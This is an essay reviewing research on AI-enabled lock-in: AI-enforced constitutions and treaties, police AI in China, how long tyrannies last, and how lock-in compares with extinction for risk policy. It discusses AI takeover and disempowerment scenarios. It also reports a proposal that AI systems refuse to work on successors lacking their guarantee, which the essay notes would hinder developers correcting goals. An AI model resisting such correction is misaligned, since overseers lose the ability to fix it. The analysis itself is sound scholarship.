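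AI would have to deal with all four causes extremely well. Even if it removed 99% of the average empire's risk of collapse, the empire would still have a 50% chance of collapsing within about 20,000 years, and some of the remaining risk might come from causes nobody has thought to list.

### Constitutions and treaties that AI enforces

MacAskill's AI-enforced constitution, from Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, can be read as an attempt to address the causes of past collapse one by one. An AGI enforces the constitution, so it no longer depends on leaders who die. The military and police systems also obey the constitution, so there are no human soldiers to mutiny, and stored copies of the AGI protect the constitution from local attacks. MacAskill compares reloading the original AGI to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to ask what they meant by the American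 constitution.

A single country could do this within its own borders. The constitution would then shape the very long-term future if that country later came to dominate the world or kept a secure share of global power.

Two countries could use the same method for a treaty. They would agree on the terms and train an AGI to enforce them. Each would then build all its military and police systems to obey the treaty, and let the other verify that it had done so. MacAskill thinks this would be possible in principle if researchers learned to read an AGI's goals from its neural weights. Both countries might gain, because a reliable treaty would spare them a war or an economic conflict. The treaty wouldn't have to last forever, and he thinks some temporary treaties would probably be desirable.

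Such a treaty could avoid the weakness that ruined Genoa's arrangement. The podestà had his own soldiers, but the clans kept theirs and continued to prepare for war. If every armed system on both sides obeyed the treaty, neither government would have a private force to strengthen. But if either could secretly build such a force, the arms race would begin again.

### Who may amend the rules

The founders of an AI-enforced constitution must decide whether anyone can change it. If nobody can, their mistakes will last as long as the constitution does. Human-enforced constitutions that are hard to amend tend not to last long, but people can abandon those. An AGI with an army might keep enforcing a constitution that everyone had come to hate.

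If somebody can amend a constitution that an AGI enforces, it will last only as long as they want it to. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe institutions that could change only through a few approved processes, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. This could protect a free society from coups while leaving it able to learn. But anyone who wanted to overturn the constitution would try to control the vote. Suppose an amendment needs two thirds of an elected assembly, and a party wins that majority by threatening candidates and spreading lies to voters. The AGI has to decide whether the vote was free. If it accepts the result, the party can legally make itself permanent, but rejecting it would mean that an AI system had overruled an election.

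AI enforcement could help with Weingast's coordination problem. Citizens would not have to agree on when to resist an unlawful order if the police systems would not carry it out. But this protection would be fragile, because citizens who had never had to organise might be unable to do so if the AGI misread the constitution or somebody captured the AGI. In Greif and Laitin's terms, AI enforcement could reinforce the rules while undermining citizens' ability to restore them.

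### Successors and suspicious rivals

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use AI to destroy them as independent states. Rivals who believed that AI would soon give it the power to do so might attack first.

A country's ordinary promises not to dominate its rivals are weak. Once it could dominate everyone, a loss of reputation or money that seems serious today might mean little to it. Its intentions could also change, because new leaders take office and power may alter the old ones. Spending a lot of money to show good faith doesn't help much either, because an aggressive government would gladly spend the same amount to avoid an attack while it prepared to dominate its rivals.

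A stronger approach is to make the feared action extremely difficult or impossible, for instance by building AI systems that refuse to help violate another country's sovereignty, whoever gives the order. Patell and Guest call this a foreclosure guarantee. It is much like MacAskill's treaty and would face the same difficulties.

The guarantee has to survive when the AI systems that carry it are replaced. AI already helps to develop new AI, so a system that would never attack another country might help build one that would. Patell and Guest suggest that each system could refuse to work on a successor unless it had the same guarantee, including the same refusal. They expect this to be extremely hard. It might also be dangerous, because developers may need to change an AI system's goals to prevent accidents, and this mechanism is designed to make that harder. Someone could also use it to lock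 in malicious principles instead of respect for sovereignty.

Small risks at each replacement would add up. Even at one replacement a century, there would be 10,000 in a million years. An even chance of keeping the guarantee that long would require a risk of no more than about 1 in 14,000 per replacement. A dominant regime could avoid the problem by never replacing its original systems with better ones. Two rivals bound by a treaty would find that harder, since each would worry that the other was secretly developing something more advanced.

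A rival would need to verify that the AI systems it could inspect were unable or unwilling to attack it, and that there were no powerful systems it hadn't seen. Ruling out hidden systems might require tracking large amounts of computing power throughout the other country. One inspection wouldn't be enough, because anyone with a model's weights can often undo its safety training cheaply. Governments would also want to keep some details secret so that rivals couldn't copy their technology. An AI system that refused to design weapons might still make scientific discoveries that people could turn into weapons without its help.

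Patell and Guest point out that a guarantee need not be perfect or permanent to prevent a war. If rivals were unsure whether the United States could ever dominate them, and expected to catch up within some years, they would need only enough reassurance to make attacking first seem like a bad idea in the meantime. So an AI-enforced treaty could keep the peace for decades with verification far too weak to keep it for a million years.

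### What AI has done for rulers so far

The best evidence comes from China. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) studied police purchases of facial recognition there by combining government contracts with news reports of 9,267 local protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020. When an area had more unrest than usual, its police bought more facial recognition the next quarter.

Testing whether the purchases worked was harder, because police buy more AI where they expect trouble. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather, which affects how likely people are to protest, and compared how much unrest similar weather produced in areas with different amounts of police AI. One standard deviation more police AI, a typical difference between areas, cut the weather's effect on unrest by about a quarter. The reduction was at least twice as large where police had also bought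 high-resolution cameras, though cameras alone made no clear difference. AI bought by other public bodies made no clear difference either, which suggests that the results don't simply reflect better-run local governments. The main result narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance in the simplest version of the analysis, but met it in versions that accounted for population.

Police departments that bought the technology hired fewer officers a year later, and a larger share of the new recruits worked at desks. This is a small step towards a state that needs fewer people to enforce its orders.

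The purchases also seem to have strengthened the firms that supplied the technology. Two years after winning their first police contract in an area with recent unrest, firms had produced about 49% more software, including products for ordinary businesses. They were also about three times as likely to start exporting. Unrest led to purchases that improved the technology, which could make later unrest easier to suppress. This looks like what Greif and Laitin call a self-reinforcing institution. However, Beraja and colleagues don't think China's stability comes mainly from AI.

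AI could also leave rulers badly informed. People who know they are being watched hide their opinions, so a system trained on what they say may report that everyone is content. Officials may give it false figures, and developers who fear the ruler may train it to flatter him. Suppressing protests can make this worse, because news of local unrest may help the central government learn what local officials are hiding.

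During China's Great Leap Forward, from 1958 to 1962, local officials greatly exaggerated their harvests. The state took grain people needed, on the assumption that it was surplus, and tens of millions starved. AI might prevent such a mistake by measuring crops from satellites instead of relying on officials. But the Communist Party survived the famine. False information is most dangerous to a ruler whose rivals can exploit his mistakes, so a regime that dominated the world could make terrible mistakes and remain in power.

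The Chinese data give some reason to expect AI to help existing autocracies last longer, though perhaps only by decades. If AI cut a revolutionary autocracy's overall risk of collapse by a quarter, far more than Beraja and colleagues claim, the regime would have an even chance of lasting about 81 years instead of 61. The data cover seven years of local unrest under a government that still relied on human police and soldiers, and they include no attempt to overthrow it. We can't infer from them how an AI-run army would behave when the founder died, when two factions disputed an amendment, or when engineers replaced the systems that enforced the rules. A regime that lasted a million years would have to survive events like these many times.

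## Whether a very long lock-in is nearly as bad as extinction

Suppose an AI-run regime rules the world for 10,000 years, about twice as long as people have had writing, and then falls. It would be the worst tyranny in history. Philosophers who study the long-term future often class such regimes with human extinction. Whether this one would be nearly as bad as extinction depends largely on how much of the future is left when it falls and how likely it had seemed to last forever.

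### Why philosophers class lock-in with extinction

Extinction would kill everyone alive and prevent everything people might have done afterwards. Earth should stay habitable for roughly another billion years, so most of the possible loss lies in the future. A permanent tyranny could destroy much of the future's value while leaving people alive. In an interview with the Los Angeles Review of Books, Ord describes "a world in chains", where a totalitarian regime has enslaved people and humanity might never escape. In *The Precipice*, he lists this kind of "unrecoverable dystopia" as an existential catastrophe, alongside extinction and a collapse from which civilisation never recovers.

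*Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves 2023) examines the two dominant definitions of existential catastrophe. Nick Bostrom's definition covers both the premature extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth and "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". Ord's definition is "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". He doesn't list extinction separately because an extinct species has no potential left.

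*Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2015) gives an example that shows why defining existential catastrophe as extinction alone is too narrow. A totalitarian regime takes over the Earth and uses mass surveillance to make rebellion impossible. Thousands of years later, a supervolcano blocks out the sun, crops fail for decades and everyone dies. Humanity had already lost nearly everything when the regime took over, and something was bound to wipe it out eventually, but a definition limited to extinction would count only the eruption as the catastrophe.

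Bostrom's definition works well for that example, but it is hard to apply to a takeover that people have a slight chance of escaping. Not counting such a takeover as an existential catastrophe would exclude just the kind of event the term was meant to cover. But if it counts as one and people later escape, the "permanent" destruction was temporary.

### Actual loss, expected loss and lost potential

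Greaves compares several ways of measuring how much an event destroys. On the simplest, actual loss, an event is an existential catastrophe if it causes the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. She measures that value by what would be lost if humanity died out painlessly today.

Suppose a dictator uses AI to take over the whole world, and the new regime looks almost certain to last forever. If the regime has a 5% chance of collapsing early, there is a 5% chance that the takeover isn't an existential catastrophe, though people would naturally call it one. Nobody living through it could know whether it was. They could still say that it had been terribly dangerous, because risk concerns what might happen.

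A definition based on actual loss can also count trivial acts as existential catastrophes. Suppose you help somebody across the road, which slightly changes when various people meet and which children they have, and a century later one of their descendants becomes a permanent world dictator. Greaves finds it a little strange to call your help an existential catastrophe, but doesn't think the definition would lead anyone to act badly, since refusing to help could just as easily have produced a dictator.

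A definition based on expected loss avoids both problems by averaging the value of possible futures, weighted by their likelihood. A takeover counts as an existential catastrophe if it greatly lowers that average, even if the regime unexpectedly falls ten years later. Cotton-Barratt and Ord prefer a definition of this kind. They call an escape an "existential eucatastrophe", borrowing J. R. R. Tolkien's word for the sudden happy turn at the end of a fairy tale. If the last hope of escape disappears, humanity suffers a second existential catastrophe, because it loses most of the expected value that remained after the first.

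Defining existential catastrophe by expected loss can go wrong when a regime hides its strength. In an example that Greaves calls "Secret lock-in", AI has made a dictatorship permanent, but only its inner circle knows. Everyone else has good reason to hope that the resistance will win. If they learned the truth, they would expect a much worse future, so a careless definition would count the discovery itself as an existential catastrophe. Greaves prefers to count only the takeover, so she asks how much worse an event would make the future, leaving aside what it reveals about harm already done.

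Greaves concludes that the third measure, lost potential, is the same as expected loss in its sensible version. Suppose "potential" means the best future that is still possible. Then a world dictatorship with a 99% chance of lasting until humanity dies out and a 1% chance of being overthrown would count as no loss, because the best possible future is as good as it was before the takeover. Defining potential as how well things would probably go if humanity acted as wisely as it could doesn't work either, because many dictatorships are disasters precisely because humanity won't act wisely.

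So a regime counts as an existential catastrophe from the moment it takes power if it is likely enough to last for most of the future, even if it isn't permanent.

### What 10,000 lost years would cost

Suppose civilisation has a billion years left and every year would be equally valuable. A regime makes the first 10,000 of them worthless, and then everything recovers fully. The loss is 0.001% of the future's value. If civilisation has only a million years left, the loss from the same regime is 1%.

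Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the regime never falls. With a billion years left, the expected loss is

10% × 100% + 90% × 0.001% ≈ 10%.

With a million years left, the expected loss is 10.9%. Either way, nearly all of the expected loss comes from the chance of permanence. With a billion years left, even a 1 in 100,000 chance that the regime is permanent adds as much to the expected loss as the 10,000 years themselves.

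An expected loss of 10% of the future's value is as bad as a 10% chance of extinction. That is an enormous danger, but it doesn't make the takeover nearly as bad as extinction. Greaves suggests that a "large fraction" of the future's value might reasonably mean 50% or 90%, so a regime that was worthless while it lasted would need roughly that chance of being permanent to count as nearly as bad.

Real regimes needn't last either exactly 10,000 years or forever. If a regime has a constant hazard rate h, and civilisation has T years left, the share of the future that it can expect to lose is

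(1 − e^(−hT)) / (hT).

| Yearly chance that the regime ends | Expected loss if a million years remain | Expected loss if a billion years remain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 0.001% |
| 1 in a million | 63% | 0.1% |
| 1 in 100 million | 99.5% | 10% |
| 1 in 10 billion | practically everything | 95% |

A regime with a one-in-a-million chance of ending each year would be a disaster on the scale of extinction if civilisation had a million years left, but a very long interruption if it had a billion. The longer civilisation could last, the smaller the share of its future it would lose to a durable but temporary lock-in, and the more it matters whether the lock-in is permanent.

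These calculations assume that every year is worth the same and that the lost years disappear. In *Shaping humanity’s longterm trajectory*, Ord treats history as a curve whose height is the value humanity achieves at each moment, so the total value of the future is the area under it. A regime that halted all progress would delay the rest of the curve by 10,000 years. If civilisation must end on a fixed date, for instance because of the sun, the delay removes the last 10,000 years, which might be the best. If value grew with the cube of time, as it might while people spread through space, the final years would be worth four times the average and the loss would be 0.004%.

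But civilisation might end because of something it does, such as inventing a technology that destroys it. The regime might delay that invention too. If so, people would still reach every later stage of history, only 10,000 years late, and the future would lose almost nothing beyond the harm the regime did while it ruled.

The results also depend on giving distant years the same weight as near ones. Economists often give later benefits less weight. At a discount rate of 1% a year, everything after the first 1,000 years would count for about 0.005% of the total, so a 10,000-year regime would be practically as bad as a permanent one. Ord rejects this kind of discounting because people matter equally whenever they live. He accepts giving later benefits less weight because humanity may not survive to enjoy them, but he would base that adjustment on an estimate of extinction risk.

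### What recovery would not restore

The loss is only 0.001% because the future might be so large. If ten billion people were alive at any time and each lived for 80 years, about 1.25 trillion people would live and die under the regime without benefiting from their descendants' freedom. That is roughly ten times as many people as have ever lived.

The arithmetic also depends on a complete recovery, and a fallen regime could leave lasting damage. If its schools and AI systems shaped people's values so thoroughly that every later year was 1% worse than it would have been, the loss over a billion years would be 1,000 times the loss from the regime's whole rule. People might eventually correct the mistake, but they might never recognise it.

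The regime could also exhaust nearby materials that its successors needed, or leave them facing a disaster that a freer society would have prepared for. If its rule added a 1% chance of extinction, the expected loss from that alone would be 1% of the future. Ten thousand years is too short, however, for the expansion of space to put many galaxies out of reach.

Decisions about space might be the hardest to reverse, because star systems may be easier to defend than to capture. Suppose the regime gave 30% of all reachable star systems to AI settlers who shared its values, and nobody could ever dislodge them. When the regime fell on Earth, people there would be free, but they would have lost 30% of what they could have had, though later trade or gifts might return some of it. A temporary government can therefore make a permanent choice, so the date it falls may be a poor measure of the harm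 it did.

### Whether freedom would have lasted

How bad a lock-in is also depends on what would have happened without it. If a free society would soon have fallen under some other regime, preventing the lock-in does less good than it seems to.

In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney analyses this problem for any attempt to make a lasting difference to the world. The attempt succeeds only if the better state persists and the worse state would have persisted without it. Tarsney calls an event that cancels the difference an "exogenous nullifying event". After someone prevents extinction, for example, a later war might kill everyone anyway, or another intelligent species might have evolved and built a civilisation in our place. If such events happen at a constant rate, the difference is as likely to survive as a regime with the same annual risk of ending. At a rate of one in 10,000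 a year, a difference made today has a 37% chance of surviving for 10,000 years and a 0.005% chance of surviving for 100,000.

The same reasoning applies to lock-in. Suppose a regime has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of falling each year, and a free society has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of falling under a similar regime. Preventing the lock-in today would then gain about 9,900 years of freedom on average (one divided by the sum of the two rates), even though the regime would have lasted an average of a million years. To gain much more, people would also have to make free societies far more secure.

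Nullifying events can reverse practical conclusions. *The epistemic challenge to longtermism* compares spending $1 million on reducing existential risks with spending it on public health in poor countries, using figures that are mostly unfavourable to the first option. In one version of the model, reducing existential risks does more good only if nullifying events happen less often than about once every 7,400 years. Tarsney finds that uncertainty about this rate strengthens the case for the long-term option, because the rate might be very low. But the case may then rest on tiny probabilities of enormous benefits, and many people distrust decisions made on that basis. A 10% chance of permanent lock-in is too high for this objection to apply, but it would apply to someone who put the chance at 1 in 100,000, because half of the expected loss would come from an outcome they were almost sure wouldn't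 happen.

### Regimes worse than extinction

A worthless future is as bad as extinction, but a cruel regime could be worse. Suppose life under a permanent regime were as bad as life in a free future would have been good. Compared with a free future, the loss would be twice that from extinction, so a 5% chance of such a regime would be as bad as a 10% chance of everyone dying.

A world ruled by a sadistic dictator isn't necessarily worse than an empty one. He might torture a million people for entertainment while ten billion others lived contentedly. Someone who weighs happiness and suffering equally might still prefer that world to extinction, but someone who gives very strong priority to preventing suffering might not.

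Even a short period of rule could be as bad as extinction if it contained enough suffering. Greaves imagines a powerful sadist who creates an astronomical number of people this century who live in constant torture. They have no descendants, and by 2200 everything is back to normal. If the victims outnumbered everyone expected to live afterwards, the expected loss could match that from extinction. She calls the case unrealistic and suggests that a definition could exclude it by requiring permanence. A 10,000-year regime would wipe out half the value of a billion-year future only if each year of it were about 50,000 times as bad as an ordinary year would have been good.

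People who give overwhelming priority to preventing suffering, or who think humans do more harm to animals than good to one another, may doubt that extinction is bad at all. Those who do can't use extinction as the measure of a catastrophe, but Greaves expects that even they would probably count a totalitarian takeover as one. On the strictest suffering-focused view, later happiness would never make up for what the regime's victims had suffered, so whether a full recovery followed would matter much less.

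### Comfort without control

Permanent disempowerment could also be pleasant. *Levels of Doom* distinguishes it from extinction and from eutopia, its term for a future that is truly good for humanity. In eutopia, people who wanted to could become far more capable than any human is now, with no permanent limit on how much they could matter. A future in which AI systems kept everyone healthy and entertained but never allowed this would fall short of eutopia.

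How much less bad disempowerment is than extinction depends on whether we measure the loss against humanity's potential or against what people have now. If AI systems left humanity the solar system and took the billions of galaxies within reach, this would probably be an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's definition, since almost all of humanity's potential would be lost. But people alive today don't have those galaxies and mostly don't expect to get them. For them, a long and comfortable life in the solar system would be vastly better than death. By Bostrom's measure, a 50% chance of comfortable disempowerment would be about five times as bad as a 10% chance of extinction, but most people alive today would probably gladly choose the disempowerment risk.

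This disagreement is one reason to name the outcomes separately. *Levels of Doom* recommends that campaigns against extinction stay focused on extinction, because not everyone will agree that disempowerment is bad or that a good future could avoid it.

The size of the loss would also depend on what the AI systems did with the galaxies. Greaves argues that other beings could replace humans without causing an existential catastrophe, provided they were intelligent and sentient. Even AI systems that felt nothing might create huge numbers of other beings with good lives. Human disempowerment would then be a loss for humans but not much of a loss overall. If the AI systems instead filled the galaxies with machinery that nobody experienced or enjoyed, the loss would be nearly total, even if the remaining humans lived comfortably.

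### Civilisations that might replace ours

Extinction may also be less final than it looks. In his Forethought essay on path dependence, MacAskill estimates that if humans died out but most other mammals survived, there is a more than 50% chance that another species would eventually rebuild civilisation. Even if no species on Earth did, he thinks there is about a 50% chance that aliens would eventually settle this part of the universe.

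Suppose that after human extinction there is a 50% chance that another intelligent species evolves on Earth and, independently, a 50% chance that aliens settle the galaxy. Another civilisation would then replace ours 75% of the time. If it was likely to be as good as ours, extinction would lose only 25% of the value at stake, on average. A permanent and worthless regime could be four times as bad if it stopped new intelligent species from evolving and kept aliens out. A 25% chance of being permanent would then make it as bad as extinction. If such a regime was confined to Earth, it couldn't keep aliens out of the rest of the galaxy, so it would be about twice as bad as extinction.

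These figures are guesses, and replacements might be much worse than humans. A new species might also take hundreds of millions of years to evolve, which would use up much of Earth's remaining time. Still, MacAskill's argument shows that the usual ranking depends on a judgement about which civilisations are better. AI systems that killed or disempowered humanity would probably build their own civilisation, so anyone who considers this a disaster for the long-term future must think that an AI civilisation would be worse than a human one. They therefore can't dismiss concerns about a human dictatorship by claiming that nobody can judge which kind of civilisation would be better.

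### People who may never exist

Nearly all of these comparisons count it as a loss when good lives are never lived. Some philosophers give such lives little or no weight. They argue that an outcome can be bad only if it is bad for somebody, and that a person who never exists isn't missing anything. Greaves notes that it is less clear how bad extinction would be on this view. It would be terrible for everyone who died, but the billion empty years afterwards might add little or nothing to the harm.

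On this view, comfortable disempowerment would be far better than extinction, and its duration would hardly matter. A regime that lasted for centuries would affect who met whom and which children they had, so its later citizens would never have existed without it. The regime wouldn't have made them worse off if their lives were worth living. But most people who hold such views would count miserable lives against it, so a cruel regime could be worse than extinction, and would be worse the longer it lasted.

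Some objections to tyranny don't depend on adding up value. Ord points out that his calculations leave out any parts of morality that aren't about value, such as personal freedoms or rules that nobody may break. Someone who believes people have a right not to live under tyranny could object just as strongly to 10,000 years of it whether a million or a trillion free years followed.

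## How much risk of lock-in may be imposed on others

People who build or regulate advanced AI have to decide which risks to accept long before anyone knows how long a lock-in would last. Their choices affect billions of people who have no part in making them. One way to decide is to express how bad a lock-in would be as a fraction, w, of how bad extinction would be. If w is 0.1, a 10% chance of lock-in is as bad as a 1% chance of extinction.

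### Setting a limit

Imagine a government that lets an AI project go ahead only if its expected harm is no worse than a 0.1% chance of extinction. (The figure is invented.) A project with a chance e of causing extinction and a chance l of causing lock-in stays within the limit if

e + w × l ≤ 0.1%.

If the project could cause lock-in but not extinction, its permitted chance of lock-in is 0.1% divided by w. That is 0.2% if w = 0.5, 10% if w = 0.01, and 0.05% for a regime twice as bad as extinction (w = 2). If the project also carries a 0.06% chance of extinction, the limit for w = 0.5 falls from 0.2% to 0.08%.

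The probability and w have to describe the same event. Suppose a takeover has a 1% chance of happening, and the resulting regime has a 10% chance of lasting forever. Someone who counts every takeover as a lock-in should use 1% and a w of about 0.1, while someone who counts only permanent ones should use 0.1% and a w of about 1. Either way the expected harm is about 0.1%, but combining the 1% with a w of 1 would overstate it tenfold.

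The value of w matters most when reducing one risk increases the other. For example, a hypothetical policy A might carry a 2% chance of extinction and a 1% chance of lock-in, while policy B carries a 1% chance of extinction and a 4% chance of lock-in. In percentage points, A's expected harm is 2 + w and B's is 1 + 4w.

| w | Expected harm of A | Expected harm of B | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
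| 0.1 | 2.1% | 1.4% | B |
| 1/3 | 2.3% | 2.3% | equal |
| 0.5 | 2.5% | 3% | A |
| 1 | 3% | 5% | A |

Moving from A to B removes one percentage point of extinction risk and adds three points of lock-in risk, so it is worthwhile only if lock-in is less than a third as bad as extinction (w < 1/3). Two people could therefore agree on these probabilities and still choose differently, because one expects the regime to be permanent and the other expects it to fall while most of the future remains. The probabilities matter just as much as w. If B's chance of lock-in were 2% instead of 4%, B would be better for any w below 1.

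### Surveys that merge the two risks

Published estimates are hard to use for this question because they rarely separate extinction from lock-in. For example, a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers included a question about the chance that AI would cause "extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Depending on the question, between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as serious as extinction, according to *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites the 38% who gave at least a 10% chance to an "extremely bad" outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at every task.

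A researcher who answers 10% might mean a 9% chance of extinction and a 1% chance of disempowerment, or the reverse. If disempowerment is a tenth as bad as extinction (w = 0.1), the first answer is equivalent to a 9.1% chance of extinction and the second to only 1.9%. Adding the two chances together assumes that w = 1, so policy A, with a total of 3%, always ranks above policy B, with 5%, even for someone who thinks lock-in is a tenth as bad as extinction. A respondent who expected humans to lose control for 10,000 years and then recover it could also reasonably leave that outcome out, because it isn't "permanent".

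Estimates from industry leaders are no clearer. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has put the chance that "something goes really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" at 10–25%. That could mean extinction, a dictatorship or a comfortable loss of control. A survey would be more useful for this purpose if respondents estimated the likelihood and duration of each outcome separately.

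### Protection that makes lock-in easier

Governments may face a choice much like the one between A and B. Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, from 2019, concerns inventions that could let almost anyone cause mass destruction. If somebody found an easy way to destroy a city with ordinary materials, and one person in a million wanted to do it, that would be about 8,000 people worldwide. The threat of prison wouldn't deter all of them, so the police would have to catch the rest before they acted.

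Bostrom describes what might be necessary if technology turned out to be extremely dangerous. Everyone would wear a device with cameras and microphones around the neck, and AI would check the recordings for suspicious behaviour. At about $140 per person per year, the system would cost less than 1% of world output. Some dangers would also require a world authority that could overrule any state that refused to take part. Bostrom recognises that the same surveillance could protect a despot from rebellion, and that a world government captured by a bad ideology might never allow anyone to try an alternative. 80,000 Hours argues that he is asking what such dangers would require, and that people who read him as an advocate of global surveillance are mistaken.

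Bryan Caplan worries more about protective measures against catastrophe than about most of the dangers themselves. In a 2008 post on the economics site Econlib, he warns that exaggerated fears of doomsday could be used to justify a world government, which could then turn totalitarian. He concludes from the record of totalitarian states that people undervalue moderation and doing nothing. Countries that did nothing special about poverty often grew rich, while some that declared total war on it starved.

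He estimates a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government will arise in the next thousand years and last at least another thousand, but the estimate depends heavily on whether the world unites. It drops to 0.1% if the number of independent countries doesn't fall, and rises to 25% if it falls to one. Taken at face value, these estimates imply that uniting the world would add about 25 percentage points of risk. With w = 0.5, unification would have to reduce the risk of extinction by more than 12 points to be worthwhile.

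This probably makes unification look worse than it is. A totalitarian state might unify the world by conquering every other country, in which case totalitarianism would cause unification rather than result from it. Caplan also counts any regime that lasts a thousand years, which could be a tiny part of the future. If one in ten of these regimes became permanent, w would be about 0.1, and unification would have to prevent only about 2.5 points of extinction risk. Still, few proposals for world government could be relied on to reduce the risk by even that much.

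Stephen Clare, who wrote the 80,000 Hours article on stable totalitarianism, estimates the danger by multiplying three chances. He has revised all three.

| Step | Earlier version | Current version |
|---|---|---|
| The technology arrives | 10%: an AI system gives whoever controls it a decisive edge | 25%: AI or other technology makes permanent rule possible |
| Someone would use it this way | 3%: a totalitarian state gets it first, or the first state becomes totalitarian | 25%: a leader or group tries to entrench its rule |
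| The attempt succeeds | 1%: the state entrenches its rule forever | 5%: the group gains a decisive advantage and entrenches itself |
| All three | 0.003%, or about 1 in 30,000 | 0.3%, or about 1 in 330 |

The current figures cover roughly the next century, and Clare is very unsure of all of them. Each revision looks modest given that uncertainty, but together they raise the result a hundredfold. If people would accept at most a 0.2% chance of lock-in, the earlier estimate would be well below that limit and the current one above it. The last factor is low partly because Clare expects other countries and the regime's own citizens to resist, so it would be too low if people took it as a reason to stop resisting.

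David Althaus, who has written about the danger of malevolent leaders, thinks the earlier estimate is far too low. He doubts that other countries would reliably unite against a totalitarian power, because autocracies often help one another, as Germany, Italy and Japan did in the 1940s. A regime wouldn't need to rule the whole world to do lasting damage. Autocracies produce perhaps 20–25% of the world's output, and if they kept that share, they might control a similar share of the future. Althaus thinks there might be a more than 1% chance that a totalitarian or fanatical regime will control a substantial part of the future and cause suffering on a vast scale.

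If that part were 20% of the future, and the regime made it worthless, a 1% chance would mean an expected loss of 0.2%. That is more than 60 times Clare's earlier figure and not far below his current one. Fanatics might also deliberately create suffering, which would raise w. In a pilot study, 22% of Althaus's religious participants at least tentatively agreed that people should create a hell to punish sinners if none existed. Agreeing with a survey question is very different from enacting a policy, but the result suggests that a ruler with such values would have plenty of supporters.

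80,000 Hours says it isn't sure how to weigh these dangers against each other. It recommends designing global institutions that intrude as little as possible, and working out which dangers need a world authority and which ones individual countries could handle. In the example, this would mean reducing policy B's 4% chance of lock-in, which may be easier than getting everyone to agree on w.

### What delay costs

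Refusing a risk can also cost lives. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. About 170,000 people die every day, and AI that was far more capable than humans might cure most of what kills them. He assumes that people now have 40 years left on average, and that with such AI they would stay as healthy as 20-year-olds and live another 1,400. If x is the chance that building it kills everyone, then building it immediately raises average life expectancy, compared with never building it, if

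(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40.

This holds for any x below about 97%. If AI added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

Bostrom also asks how long people should wait while researchers make AI safer, since the choice is rarely between launching it now and never launching it. In his basic model, if safety work reduces the risk by a tenth each year, the best delay is about nine years when the initial risk is 50% and about eight months when it is 20%. He prefers to move quickly until AGI exists and then pause briefly before using it widely, because researchers can learn most by testing the real system.

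In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones weighs the risk of extinction against economic growth. By standard estimates, a year of life in the United States is worth about six times what a person consumes in a year. Jones imagines AI that makes consumption grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of extinction for every year people use it. Using it for one more year means a 1% chance of losing something worth six years' consumption. That is an expected loss of 6% of a year's consumption, which is less than the 10% gain. But as people get richer, they value extra money less and extra life more. They should stop using the AI when a year of life is worth ten times their yearly consumption.

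How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. If it loses value slowly, people should use the AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a one in three chance of extinction. Under an assumption Jones finds more plausible, they should stop after four and a half years, at a total risk of about 4%. If the yearly risk were 2%, they shouldn't start at all, because each year they would lose 12% and gain 10%.

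In another version of Jones's model, people face the whole risk at once. On the more cautious assumption, they should accept up to a 4.9% chance of extinction, or up to 29% if the AI would also halve death rates. Jones doesn't include lock-in, but it is easy to add. If people under a lock-in lost a fraction w of the value that successful AI would have brought them, each percentage point of lock-in risk would count as w points of extinction risk. With w = 0.5 and no risk of extinction, the limits on lock-in risk would be 9.8% without the fall in death rates and 58% with it.

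Bostrom considers only the interests of people alive today. With life extension, a long but temporary lock-in would matter more to them than to someone who counts every future generation. A billion-year future would lose very little to a 10,000-year regime if everything then recovered. But if people alive today lived another 1,400 years on average, fewer than one in a thousand would outlive the regime, so for them it would be practically permanent.

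The 97% figure has drawn strong criticism. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the case for rushing abhorrent in present circumstances. Another critic points out that average life expectancy is the same whether there is a 97% chance that everyone dies or a certainty that 97% of people do. Almost nobody thinks a government would be justified in killing 97% of its citizens so that the rest could live for 1,400 years. Bostrom's later models take more account of people's dislike of gambling with their lives, and he says that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. Jones acknowledges that he treats a 10% chance of extinction as equivalent to the death of a tenth of the population, and that many people would be more cautious about extinction.

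### Keeping the choice open

Comparing the expected results of acting now and never acting leaves out the value of being able to decide later. *Metis AI* (Li, 2026) summarises a classic result from environmental economics by Arrow and Fisher (1974). When a decision is irreversible and its consequences are uncertain, keeping the ability to choose differently as new information arrives has extra value, which Arrow and Fisher called quasi-option value.

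A government might, for example, be able to give an AI system permanent power to enforce its rules for settling space. If there is a 60% chance that the rules are good and would gain 10 units of value, and a 40% chance that they are bad and would lose 10, adopting them now is worth 2 units on average. If the government instead waits 20 years, it loses 1 unit of value but learns whether the rules are good. It would then adopt them only if they are good, so waiting is worth 60% × 10 − 1 = 5 units on average. Waiting is worth 3 units more only because the government can still reject the rules if they are bad.

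This reasoning favours caution about lock-in even when the expected value of a particular lock-in is positive, but it doesn't always favour delay. Waiting is valuable only if people learn something and still have the power to act on it, and those who die in the meantime lose all their options. A pause in AI development could also become a lock-in. Bostrom warns that enforcing a pause might require a powerful control apparatus that pushed the world towards totalitarianism, or that a brief moratorium might become permanent. Each time the deadline arrived, those in charge might prefer to wait a little longer, and a new generation would then find its own reasons for delay.

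So how a pause ends matters as much as its intended length. If the leading company slows down by itself, the pause ends when a competitor catches up, regardless of what anyone wants. An international ban with strict enforcement has no such limit, because development could not continue anywhere. Bostrom suggests that if American and Chinese projects were equally advanced, both countries could suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that their biggest data centres were idle.

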